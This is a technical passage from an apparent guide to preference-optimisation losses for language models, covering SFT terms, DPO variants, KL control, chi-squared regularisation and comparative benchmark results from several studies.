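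According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the SFT term helps because the preferred response can be very different from what the model would write, so a model trained with DPO alone may learn to recognise good reasoning without learning to produce it. This does not fit the experiment well, because the model had written almost all the preferred solutions itself. Pang and colleagues consider it unclear whether the term is necessary when the responses come from other models.

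### A well-trained model that did worse

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports the opposite result with a similar method. The team trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B to solve GSM8K and MATH problems with a Python interpreter. They first fine-tuned it for three passes over about 510,000 worked solutions, then ran three rounds of DPO with and without an SFT term. In a second comparison, they fine-tuned the model for only 100 steps and ran one round of DPO.

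| Starting model and test | Start | DPO | DPO with SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes, GSM8K | 77.5 | 83.9 | 81.7 |
| Three passes, MATH | 46.1 | 51.2 | 49.5 |
| 100 steps, GSM8K | 50.8 | 57.8 | 61.0 |
| 100 steps, MATH | 23.7 | 27.9 | 30.1 |

The SFT term helped the barely trained model and hurt the well-trained one. Most of these differences are small enough that each could be due to chance, but the two tests agree in both cases. The team concludes that the term helps when the starting model is underfitted, meaning it has not yet learned the task well from examples. That would fit Pang and colleagues' results, since they started from a general chat model.

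However, the two comparisons also differ in the number of rounds. With the SFT term, the well-trained model peaked in the second round, so the harm may come from repeating the process. Each round trains on the model's own solutions, and the term concentrates probability on solutions that the model already writes, which leaves less variety for the next set of pairs. Pang and colleagues' model kept improving over four rounds on GSM8K, although its gains shrank from 17.5 points to 0.5. They also raised the sampling temperature in the last two rounds to get more incorrect solutions.

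A developer should not judge the SFT term by displacement alone. In the third round, preferred solutions had an average log-probability of −126 with the term and −166 without it, while rejected solutions averaged −222 and −350. The term kept the preferred solutions more likely, as intended, but the model trained with it solved fewer problems.

Lowering the learning rate also kept DPO stable. At $10^{-6}$, the model's reasoning collapsed after a few steps, but at $2\times10^{-7}$ or $4\times10^{-7}$, with solutions sampled from recent versions of the model, DPO improved the model without an SFT term. Pang and colleagues used $7\times10^{-7}$ on a much larger model, so their plain DPO might have done better at a lower rate.

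### Safety training: an SFT term or better pairs

In safety training, displacement can undo what the developer is trying to teach. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses per request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a general-purpose reward model chose between them.

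Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused most of the requests before this training, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. Training on those pairs was like teaching a model to prefer "No" to "Never". The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and it fell similarly on held-out requests. The training did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop.

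Adding an SFT term prevented the fall in refusal rates, but filtering the data raised them more. The team kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores and trained with the ordinary DPO loss. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped again. Training on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many models also avoided the problem, because its preferred and rejected responses were more distinct.

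Filtering probably did better because the pairs it discarded were mostly two refusals or two non-refusals, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate. The remaining pairs were more likely to contain one refusal and one non-refusal, and so to show the difference the developer cared about. An SFT term cannot repair a pair with two non-refusals, because the preferred response complies with an unsafe request and the term trains the model to imitate it.

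The result does not show that filtering is better in general. The refusal task has a clear right answer, and discarding 95% of the pairs would do much more harm in a dataset that covers many subjects. Filtering and an SFT term can also be used together.

### Losses that use an SFT term instead of a reference model

Some losses drop the reference model altogether and rely on an SFT term to keep the preferred response likely, as RRHF does. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) does this for a loss that otherwise resembles DPO's. Winata and colleagues describe its purpose as saving memory and time. Its loss is

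$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}\right)-\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), a paper on machine translation, derives its SFT term from a KL constraint that keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$, the distribution that produced the preferred responses. The algebra is the same as for EXPO's imitation term, with $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ in place of the reference model. CPO's SFT term is therefore a KL penalty towards the preferred data rather than the policy's starting point. The derivation also treats the recorded response as the only one that $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ can produce for its prompt, so the penalty reaches zero only when the policy always gives that response. This may be acceptable for translation, where a sentence has a limited number of good versions, but it risks label overfitting for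 open-ended requests.

In the running example, CPO's preference term is 0.72 and its SFT term is 19. At $\beta=0.1$, the SFT term's gradient with respect to R1's log-probability is also about 20 times as large as the preference term's, so CPO as published mostly trains the model to imitate R1 for this pair.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) uses the average log-probability per token. Let $q$ be the exponential of that average, which is a typical probability for one token of the response. The loss is

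$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log q_w-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{q_w}{1-q_w}-\log\frac{q_l}{1-q_l}\right)$$

$q$ is 0.150 for R1 and 0.157 for R2, so the SFT part is 1.9 and the preference part is 0.72 before weighting. The odds $q/(1-q)$ are close to $q$ when $q$ is small, so the loss here behaves much like one based on a ratio of probabilities. When a response is very likely, a small change in $q$ changes the odds a lot.

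Averaging weakens the protection against displacement. In the earlier displacement example, CPO's loss would have risen from 20.8 to 22.6. ORPO's SFT part would have risen by 0.20 and its preference part would have fallen by 0.18, so its total loss would have fallen for $\lambda$ above about 1.1.

*SimPO* (2024) shows that a loss can work with neither a reference model nor an SFT term. It compares average log-probabilities and asks for a fixed gap $\gamma$ between them:

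$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Like DPO's loss, SimPO's depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so both responses can become less likely while the loss falls. SimPO models still outscored the fine-tuned models they started from on nearly every measure in the paper's main comparison. Removing the reference model therefore doesn't require adding an SFT term, at least for general chat.

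### When a fall is harmless

Some fall in log-probability is to be expected when the model has written its own training responses. Averaged over everything that the reference model produces, the log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

If both responses in every pair are ordinary samples from the reference model, any change in the policy lowers their combined average log-probability. The average for the preferred responses can therefore rise only if the average for the rejected ones falls by more. Training on real datasets departs from this because developers select the responses and because a model can memorise a small dataset.

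Yan and colleagues' tests on real models fit this account. They trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems. The preferred solutions came from either the 33-billion-parameter model or the dataset, and the rejected ones came from that model or a weaker Qwen model. GPT-4 then graded answers to two sets of problems. The table shows the change in the preferred solutions' log-probability per token and the percentage of answers that received full marks.

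| Preferred, rejected | 13B, change | 13B, full marks | 33B, change | 33B, full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 32.2 | | 44.5 |
| Baichuan2, Baichuan2 | −0.050 | 37.1 | −0.003 | 47.5 |
| Dataset, Baichuan2 | +0.051 | 32.9 | +0.158 | 44.2 |
| Baichuan2, Qwen | +0.068 | 28.3 | +0.002 | 44.5 |
| Dataset, Qwen | +0.085 | 26.8 | +0.057 | 46.6 |

The only data that made the preferred solutions less likely also produced the best result on both models. If the log-probability of a 200-token solution falls by 0.05 per token, the whole solution becomes about 22,000 times less likely. This need not be harmful, because a mathematical solution has very many equally good wordings, and the probability can move to them. In the single-token experiments, "Yes" lost almost all its probability under Llama-3-8B, but the model's answer did not change.

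A fall in the preferred response's probability is more dangerous when few responses are acceptable and the alternatives are harmful, as in refusal training. Razin and colleagues suggest that the fall is often benign in general instruction following, since many models trained with DPO perform well there. The two cases can't be told apart from the preferred response's log-probability alone, because it doesn't show which other responses became more likely.

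### Choosing the term and checking its effect

Current recipes differ widely in the weight they give the SFT term. Llama 3 was trained using DPO with an SFT term weighted 0.2. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the term was added to keep responses in the desired format and to stop the preferred ones from losing log-probability. For TRL, a software library for training language models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends combining the DPO and SFT losses, each weighted 1.0, when training on reasoning. In the 2026 experiments on mismatch in reference-based training, a weight of 0.03 gave the best chat results.

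These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing whether the code sums or averages the log-probabilities. The next table compares the SFT term's gradient weight on a 200-token response with DPO's gradient weight at the start of training, which is $\beta/2$, or 0.05 at $\beta=0.1$.

| SFT weight | Over tokens | SFT pull on total log-probability | Relative to DPO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Averaged | 0.001 | 0.02 |
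| 1.0 | Averaged | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | Summed | 0.2 | 4 |
| 1.0 | Summed | 1.0 | 20 |

Pang and colleagues averaged the SFT loss over tokens, so for a response of this length their SFT term began at roughly a tenth of DPO's strength. The two would have been equally strong once the margin reached about 29.

With a small weight, the SFT term may not stop displacement from lowering the total loss. In the earlier displacement example, the DPO loss fell by 0.14, while R1's SFT loss, averaged over its ten tokens, rose by 0.2. The total loss would have risen with an SFT weight of 1.0, but fallen by 0.10 with a weight of 0.2. The smaller weight can still help, because displacement is a side effect of the responses sharing model parameters, and a slight push to raise the preferred response's likelihood may be enough to offset it.

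The choice of which response to imitate matters as much as the weight on the SFT term. Most recipes imitate the preferred response in each pair, so the quality of the target depends on the comparison that selected it. In the ARC experiments, a solution counted as correct if it reached the right option, which a guess among four options does a quarter of the time. Pang and colleagues' model improved despite this noise. When both responses may be bad, such as when neither refuses a harmful request, a developer can leave out the SFT term for that pair, imitate a trusted response instead, or discard the pair.

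Logging the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses separately during training can reveal displacement that the margin alone can hide. If the preferred response's log-probability falls, it helps to read samples from the model and measure the behaviour that training was meant to change, such as the refusal rate or the share of problems solved. If that behaviour is getting worse, the experiments above suggest trying a lower learning rate and more distinct pairs as well as an SFT term.

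## What KL control does and does not prevent

KL control keeps a policy near the reference model, where learned rewards are most likely to be accurate. But offline losses such as DPO do not measure the KL divergence, so they may not limit it. Even a correctly measured KL penalty can let the policy rely on responses that the data barely cover.

### DPO, IPO and SLiC as one family

DPO and IPO both reduce a pair of responses to one number, the log-ratio margin $h$, as does the version of SLiC without an SFT term. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write all three losses in the same form:

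$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta h)\big]$$

Preference learning can be treated as classification. The sign of the margin $h$ predicts which response won, and its size measures confidence. A loss that counts wrong predictions has no useful gradient, so statisticians use smoother substitutes, and each substitute $f$ gives a preference loss. The only requirement is that $f$ slopes downwards at zero, so that training starts by widening the margin.

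| Method | $f(z)$, with $z=\beta h$ | Large margin on a unanimous pair | Relative strength near the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | Keeps growing, ever more slowly | 0.5 |
| IPO | $(z-1)^2$ | Shrinks back to the target | 1 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,1-z)$ | Stops growing | 0 |
| Exponential | $e^{-z}$ | Keeps growing, ever more slowly | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0,1-z)^2$ | Stops growing | 1 |
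| Savage | $1/(1+e^{z})^2$ | Keeps growing, ever more slowly | 0.5 |

The last three were established classification losses that nobody had yet used for alignment. The Savage loss is bounded and therefore not convex, although Tang and colleagues describe the whole family as convex. In this notation, IPO's target margin is $1/\beta$, which matches the earlier formula if $\tau=\beta/2$.

The third column shows why DPO loses KL control on unanimous preferences and IPO does not. The last column is the ratio $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$, which measures how strongly a loss keeps the model near the reference model at the start of training. It is zero for SLiC because the loss is linear until $\beta h$ reaches 1. By this measure, DPO needs twice the $\beta$ of IPO for the same regularisation. An experiment that uses the same $\beta$ for both therefore compares different amounts of regularisation as well as different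 losses.

### Measuring drift on the data or on the policy's samples

When the margins are small, every smooth loss in the family is approximately

$$f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{data}}[h]+\tfrac12 f''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{data}}[h^2]$$

The middle part rewards wider margins. The last part penalises them, and this is the offline regularisation that stands in for a KL penalty.

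The gradient of the KL divergence has a similar form. With $u$ for the log-ratio of a single response, it is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[u\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\tfrac12u^2\big]$$

where the samples stay fixed while one takes the gradient inside the brackets. Both penalties therefore shrink squared log-ratios, but the offline one does so on recorded responses and the KL penalty on responses that the policy currently writes. If the policy starts to write something new, only the KL penalty acts on it directly. The offline penalty also depends only on the margin, so it allows likelihood displacement, as IPO's loss does.

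The offline penalty and the KL divergence are both zero when the policy equals the reference model, but reducing one need not reduce the other. Tang and colleagues built a simple case in which the reference model is a curve with three humps and the policy is the same curve shifted sideways. The offline penalty had several low points, some far from zero shift, so training could settle at one of those while the KL divergence stayed high.

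They then measured the offline penalty and the KL divergence while training a summarisation model. At large values of $\beta$, the two rose and fell together. At small values, the penalty grew quickly and was a poor guide to the KL divergence. Even at large values, the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 30 while the penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3, so a small absolute change in the penalty went with a change about ten times as large in the KL divergence. Offline losses can therefore limit KL divergence only loosely, and they work worst when the policy has already moved far.

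### Where quality peaks

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested how much this matters in practice. It trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When $\beta$ was small, most runs of the largest model did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data and then got worse. No model had seen any pair twice by then, so memorising repeated examples can't explain the decline. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the win rates roughly followed

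$$d\,(a-b\log d)$$

which peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. This is the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the results support a rise and fall more clearly than they support this exact formula.

Model size made a large difference. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest at a given $\beta$ and began to get worse almost immediately. IPO kept the KL divergence lower than DPO or SLiC did at the same $\beta$, and showed little or no overoptimisation with the largest model.

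This supports IPO's bounded target, but part of the advantage may come from IPO constraining the policy more strongly at a given $\beta$. Tang and colleagues compared the losses over a wide range of $\beta$, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the gold judge. The curves of quality against KL divergence looked alike for the different losses, with peaks of similar height at similar distances from the reference model. IPO peaked at a $\beta$ of about 1 and most of the others at about 10. In a second test, with PaLM 2 as the judge, all the losses again had similar best results, and the choice of $\beta$ mattered more than the choice of loss. On this evidence, IPO makes it easier to stop at a good distance from the reference model, but its best policy is no better than DPO's.

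A developer can't find that distance from the usual training measurements. In the Pythia experiments, models of the same size did not write better summaries when they classified more preference pairs correctly or had a lower loss. Finding the peak required judging the policy's own outputs.

Tight KL control also did not remove length bias, a well-known flaw. The team tested how closely each policy's log-ratios tracked the length of its responses. The link was strongest for small models and, at every size, for policies that stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a policy with little room to change relies on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the shape of the quality curve but did not remove the decline in quality.

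IPO's bounded target did not keep probability on responses in the training data either. In a small test with a recurrent network trained on one preference between two short sequences, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of probability to sequences outside the data at $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The DPO results varied a lot between runs, as expected if many different policies minimise the same loss.

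### A response that is rare under the reference model

These results could mean that offline losses implement KL control badly. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL divergence itself is too weak a penalty for offline training, and propose adding the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac12\left(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]-1\right)$$

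The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. The difference is greatest for responses the reference model rarely generates.

Suppose one response is rare and the reward model wrongly scores it 1 point above all the others. The second and third columns below give each divergence if the policy raises that response's probability to 50% and shrinks the rest in proportion. The last two columns give the response's probability under the best policy at $\beta=0.1$, first with a KL penalty alone and then with both penalties.

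| Reference probability | KL at 50% | Chi-squared at 50% | Optimum, KL only | Optimum, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.89 | 99.96% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 2.76 | 125 | 96% | 0.9% |
| 0.0001% | 6.21 | 125,000 | 2.2% | 0.0009% |

In the middle row, a single false reward raises a response's probability from 0.1% to nearly 100% despite the KL penalty. With both penalties, the probability stays below 1%.

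There is a statistical reason to penalise the ratio. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the reward model's error on a response. Its average size under the policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[|\Delta|\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}|\Delta|\right]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]\cdot\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\Delta^2\big]}$$

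The first factor under the root is $1+2D_{\chi^2}$, so the chi-squared divergence limits how much worse the reward model can be on the new policy's responses than on responses like those in the training data. The second factor is the error on responses like those in the training data, which a developer can measure. In the middle row of the table, the mean squared error under the reference model is only 0.001. When the new policy gives the bad response 50% of the time, the bound is $\sqrt{250\times0.001}=0.5$, which is also the actual average error. The KL divergence of 2.76 does not similarly show that the error could be this large.

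### The chi-squared loss

Huang and colleagues call their method χPO (chi-squared preference optimisation). A chi-squared penalty alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the substitution that turns RLHF's objective into DPO's loss. They therefore keep the KL penalty as well, and the same substitution then gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\mathrm{PO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\,\phi(\rho_w)-\beta\,\phi(\rho_l)\big]\Big),\qquad\phi(\rho)=\rho+\log\rho$$

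where $\rho$ is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Clipping keeps the quantity in brackets between $-2R$ and $2R$ if rewards lie between 0 and $R$. Once a pair reaches the upper limit its gradient is zero, so the published loss also limits label overfitting. Without the clipping and the extra $\rho$, it would be DPO.

In the running example, R1 has a ratio of 2.72 and R2 of 0.61, so χPO's margin, $\phi(\rho_w)-\phi(\rho_l)$, is 3.61, compared with 1.5 for DPO. At $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 3 would match the 57% preference implied by the labels, so the policy hasn't moved far enough under DPO but has already moved slightly too far under χPO.

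With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, χPO's optimum can raise a response's probability by a factor of roughly 11, compared with up to 22,000 under a KL penalty alone. This limits good responses too. Even if a one-in-a-thousand response really were the best, χPO would keep it below 1% at this setting, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to teach a model something it rarely does.

The experiments used a Pythia model with about one billion parameters on Reddit summaries, and GPT-4o was the judge. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three runs.

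| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

DPO at $\beta=0.005$ collapsed, while χPO stayed usable. But the best result for each method is the same within the margin of error, and the χPO policies had a much lower KL divergence at the same $\beta$. The experiment shows that χPO degrades less than DPO when $\beta$ is small or training runs for too many passes, but not that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

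### Where an SFT term fails and chi-squared helps

Huang and colleagues also use a four-response example to compare χPO with DPO plus an SFT term. The reference model writes a decent answer half the time, each of two rare answers 0.5% of the time, and a poor answer otherwise. One rare answer is excellent and the other is worthless, but the learner does not know which is which. With 100 recorded pairs, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the learner then has to guess.

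The table shows what happens at $\beta=0.1$ if it guesses wrongly.

| | Decent | Rare, excellent | Rare, worthless | Poor | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Reference model | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 49% | 0.26 |
| DPO | 40% | 0.003% | 60% | 0.3% | 0.20 |
| χPO | 93% | 0.04% | 2.9% | 3.7% | 0.47 |

χPO makes the same wrong guess as DPO but bets much less on it. DPO also displays likelihood displacement here, since the decent and the poor answers, the only two in the data, both lose probability. Under χPO the decent answer gains.

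An SFT term can't help in this example. The learner chooses between two policies, one for each guess, that differ only in which rare answer they favour. Both give the reference model's samples the same average log-probability, so the SFT term that Huang and colleagues analyse is equal for both, whatever its weight. An SFT term on the recorded preferred responses would also be equal for both, because neither rare answer is among them. Raising $\beta$ reduces the harm from a wrong guess, but it also limits how much the policy can improve on other prompts where the data are clear. In a version with two prompts, Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with the SFT term can't match χPO's rate of improvement as the data grow, whatever the value of $\beta$.

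The example depends on restricting the learner to two policies. A more flexible model could lower both rare answers together, and an SFT term on the decent answer would push it to do so. The convexity condition in RPO's theorem guarantees this flexibility. A language model falls between these two cases, because it can represent a vast number of policies but can't adjust each response independently. An SFT term may therefore work on some prompts and fail on others, depending on how the model generalises from the responses it imitates.

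### What the data must cover

χPO's guarantee depends on the coverage of the policy used for comparison, measured by $C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$. With the best choice of $\beta$, its shortfall against that policy is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$ for $n$ pairs. A comparison policy that always gives the decent answer above has $C=2$. One that always gives the excellent rare answer has $C=200$, so matching it takes about 100 times as much data. The guarantee includes the same exponential dependence on the range of rewards as RPO's.

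This result depends on the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences can be circular, no offline method can guarantee a good policy from data that cover only that policy well. The data must also cover the responses that could beat it.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares the coverage that DPO, IPO and RLHF need. Its version of online RLHF samples new responses but trains the reward model on a fixed dataset, so it collects no new human judgements.

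| Method | Policies the data must cover |
|---|---|
| DPO, IPO | Every policy that training could produce |
| RLHF with a sampled KL penalty | Every policy within a certain KL divergence of the reference model |
| χPO | Only the policy used for comparison |

Their counterexample for DPO has three responses, and the reference model never writes the third. Suppose DPO's implied reward is too low by just 0.01 on each of the other two. At $\beta=0.1$, each then has about 10% less probability than it should, because $e^{-0.01/0.1}\approx0.90$, and the missing probability goes to the third. The KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, although the policy fits the data almost perfectly. RLHF avoids this if its rewards are bounded, because giving any probability to a response that the reference model never writes would add an infinite KL penalty.

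DPO may be better than the proof suggests. In the proof, a policy's score is its reward minus a KL penalty, and the infinite loss comes entirely from the penalty. The average reward can fall by at most about a tenth of the reward range. Real language models also give every response a nonzero probability, so the KL divergence would be large but finite.

The guarantee for RLHF is also weak. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the proof limits the KL divergence to 20 at $\beta=0.1$. The team calculates that a policy within that limit could still give a response 50% probability, up to $e^{40}$ times its probability under the reference policy. They conjecture that KL control is not strong enough to guarantee good results when the data cover only the best policy. Huang and colleagues hold the same view.

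### Adding a sampled KL penalty to DPO

Song and colleagues used this analysis to design hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds an explicit KL penalty to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on recorded pairs, samples new responses from the policy, and estimates the KL penalty from those samples. Nobody has to judge the new responses, so HyPO needs no reward model. But without judgements, the KL penalty discourages good new responses as well as bad ones.

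They tested HyPO on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. The numbers are means over three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO lowered the KL divergence by 29–40% compared with DPO and won more comparisons. On the smaller model, the 4-point gain in win rate is uncertain because it is less than twice the standard deviation of either method's runs. PPO still did better than HyPO. When the team extended the larger model's training to five passes, KL divergence also grew less with HyPO than with DPO.

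In a second test, they trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback.

| Benchmark | Before training | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.0 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| GSM8K | 74.9 | 73.6 | 73.8 |

On MT-Bench, HyPO only matched the starting model, so the sampled penalty mainly prevented a decline in score. On AlpacaEval 2, the penalty also raised the score above DPO's. These results show that DPO's implicit KL control was too weak at the chosen setting. DPO with a larger $\beta$ might also have reached a lower KL divergence and a higher win rate, so sampling may not be the only remedy.

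Online methods may also do better because they use a separate preference model. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, ran controlled experiments on iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples new responses and labels them with a preference model. The preference model was a key reason iterative training beat offline training. Zhang's method trains such a model and then transfers its graded preferences to the policy offline. The finding fits the suggestion by Azar and colleagues that RLHF benefits from a regularised reward model, which adding a KL penalty to DPO does not provide.

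### When restraint gets in the way

Both kinds of control can also block useful changes. Song and colleagues describe a model with three responses, where the second has features halfway between those of the first and the third. Suppose each response starts with a probability of 33%, the first is the best, and the data contain only comparisons in which the second beats the third. Training moves the model away from the third response's features and towards the first's. After a moderate amount of training, the probabilities might be 67%, 24% and 9%. The policy has improved because the best response is now the most likely, even though it was not in the comparisons and the preferred response lost probability.

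An SFT term on the second response would oppose this shift, because it trains the model to keep writing the second-best answer. A KL penalty would also oppose it, but less directly, because it penalizes any large change from the reference model. In the Pythia experiments, win rates at first improved as the preferred responses lost probability and only later got worse, which suggests that such gains occur in real models.

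The need for a KL penalty also depends on where the reward comes from. Unlike a learned reward model, a program that checks a numerical answer stays accurate however far the policy moves, so the penalty is mostly unnecessary for keeping the reward accurate. The other reason for the penalty, the risk that the policy collapses onto a few answers, remains. RRHF's online run needed a KL penalty despite its SFT term, and it used a learned reward model that the policy could exploit.

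### The missing comparison

None of these experiments varies both an SFT term and a KL penalty in the same set-up. Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO but not with DPO plus an SFT term. Huang and colleagues argue against the SFT term in theory but also left it out of their experiments. In the RPO experiments, Liu and colleagues added an SFT term without testing stronger KL control.

Results on GSM8K suggest that an SFT term and a KL penalty affect the model differently. RPO's SFT term raised the score by 4.5 points over DPO, while HyPO's sampled KL penalty raised it by 0.2. An SFT term can improve a model by training it on worked solutions, while a KL penalty can only preserve abilities the reference model already had. However, the two studies used different models, and HyPO trained only the last four layers, so the difference could have other causes.

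A fair test would train the same model on the same dataset with several SFT weights, several KL coefficients, and combinations of the two, and would also tune $\beta$ for plain DPO. Without that tuning, almost any added regularization can look helpful. At $\beta=0.005$, χPO beat DPO by more than 35 points, but at $\beta=0.05$ with one pass through the data, it led by less than one point.

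## Head-to-head tests of the losses

Most of the results so far come from papers that proposed one loss and tested it against a few others. LiPO compared more losses, but omitted the SFT terms of the original SLiC-HF and PRO. Several other studies tested many losses on the same models and data. They disagree on which loss is best, though one shows a fairly consistent difference between losses with an SFT term and those without.

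### Nine losses in four set-ups

*SimPO* compares its own loss with eight others on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The other losses include KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO.

In two "Base" set-ups, the team fine-tuned a pretrained model on chat data and then trained it on the recorded pairs in UltraFeedback. In two "Instruct" set-ups, they started from a released chat model and took only the prompts from UltraFeedback. The model wrote five responses to each prompt, and PairRM, an open reward model, picked the best and worst as a pair. Because every set-up used pairs, RRHF learned from two responses per prompt instead of its usual six.

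The team searched four learning rates for every loss, along with the loss's own settings: $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO, $\tau$ from 0.01 to 1 for IPO, and SFT weights from 0.1 to 10 for RRHF. The table gives the Instruct results. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled, and Arena-Hard is a set of 500 harder, mostly technical questions. The last column comes from a rerun that used a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to choose the pairs.

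| Method | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama-3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3, Arena-Hard | Llama-3 relabelled, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1 | 12.6 | 26.0 | 22.3 | 26.0 |
| RRHF | 25.3 | 18.1 | 31.3 | 26.5 | 37.9 |
| SLiC-HF | 24.1 | 18.9 | 26.9 | 26.2 | 33.9 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 16.3 | 40.3 | 32.6 | 48.2 |
| IPO | 20.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 | 30.5 | 46.8 |
| CPO | 23.8 | 22.6 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 34.1 |
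| KTO | 24.5 | 17.9 | 33.1 | 26.4 | 34.1 |
| ORPO | 24.5 | 20.8 | 28.5 | 25.8 | 38.1 |
| SimPO | 32.1 | 21.0 | 44.7 | 33.8 | 53.7 |

The paper prints the Base results twice, and for Llama-3 the two versions assign the scores of RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO to different methods. The Instruct results are therefore safer to rely on for those three losses.

SimPO has the best AlpacaEval 2 score in every column. The order of the older losses depends on the model. RRHF beat IPO by 5 points on Mistral but lost to it by 4.3 on Llama-3. Each score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Both comparisons used the same prompts, sampling procedure, reward model and judge. The main difference was the starting model, which also wrote the training responses.

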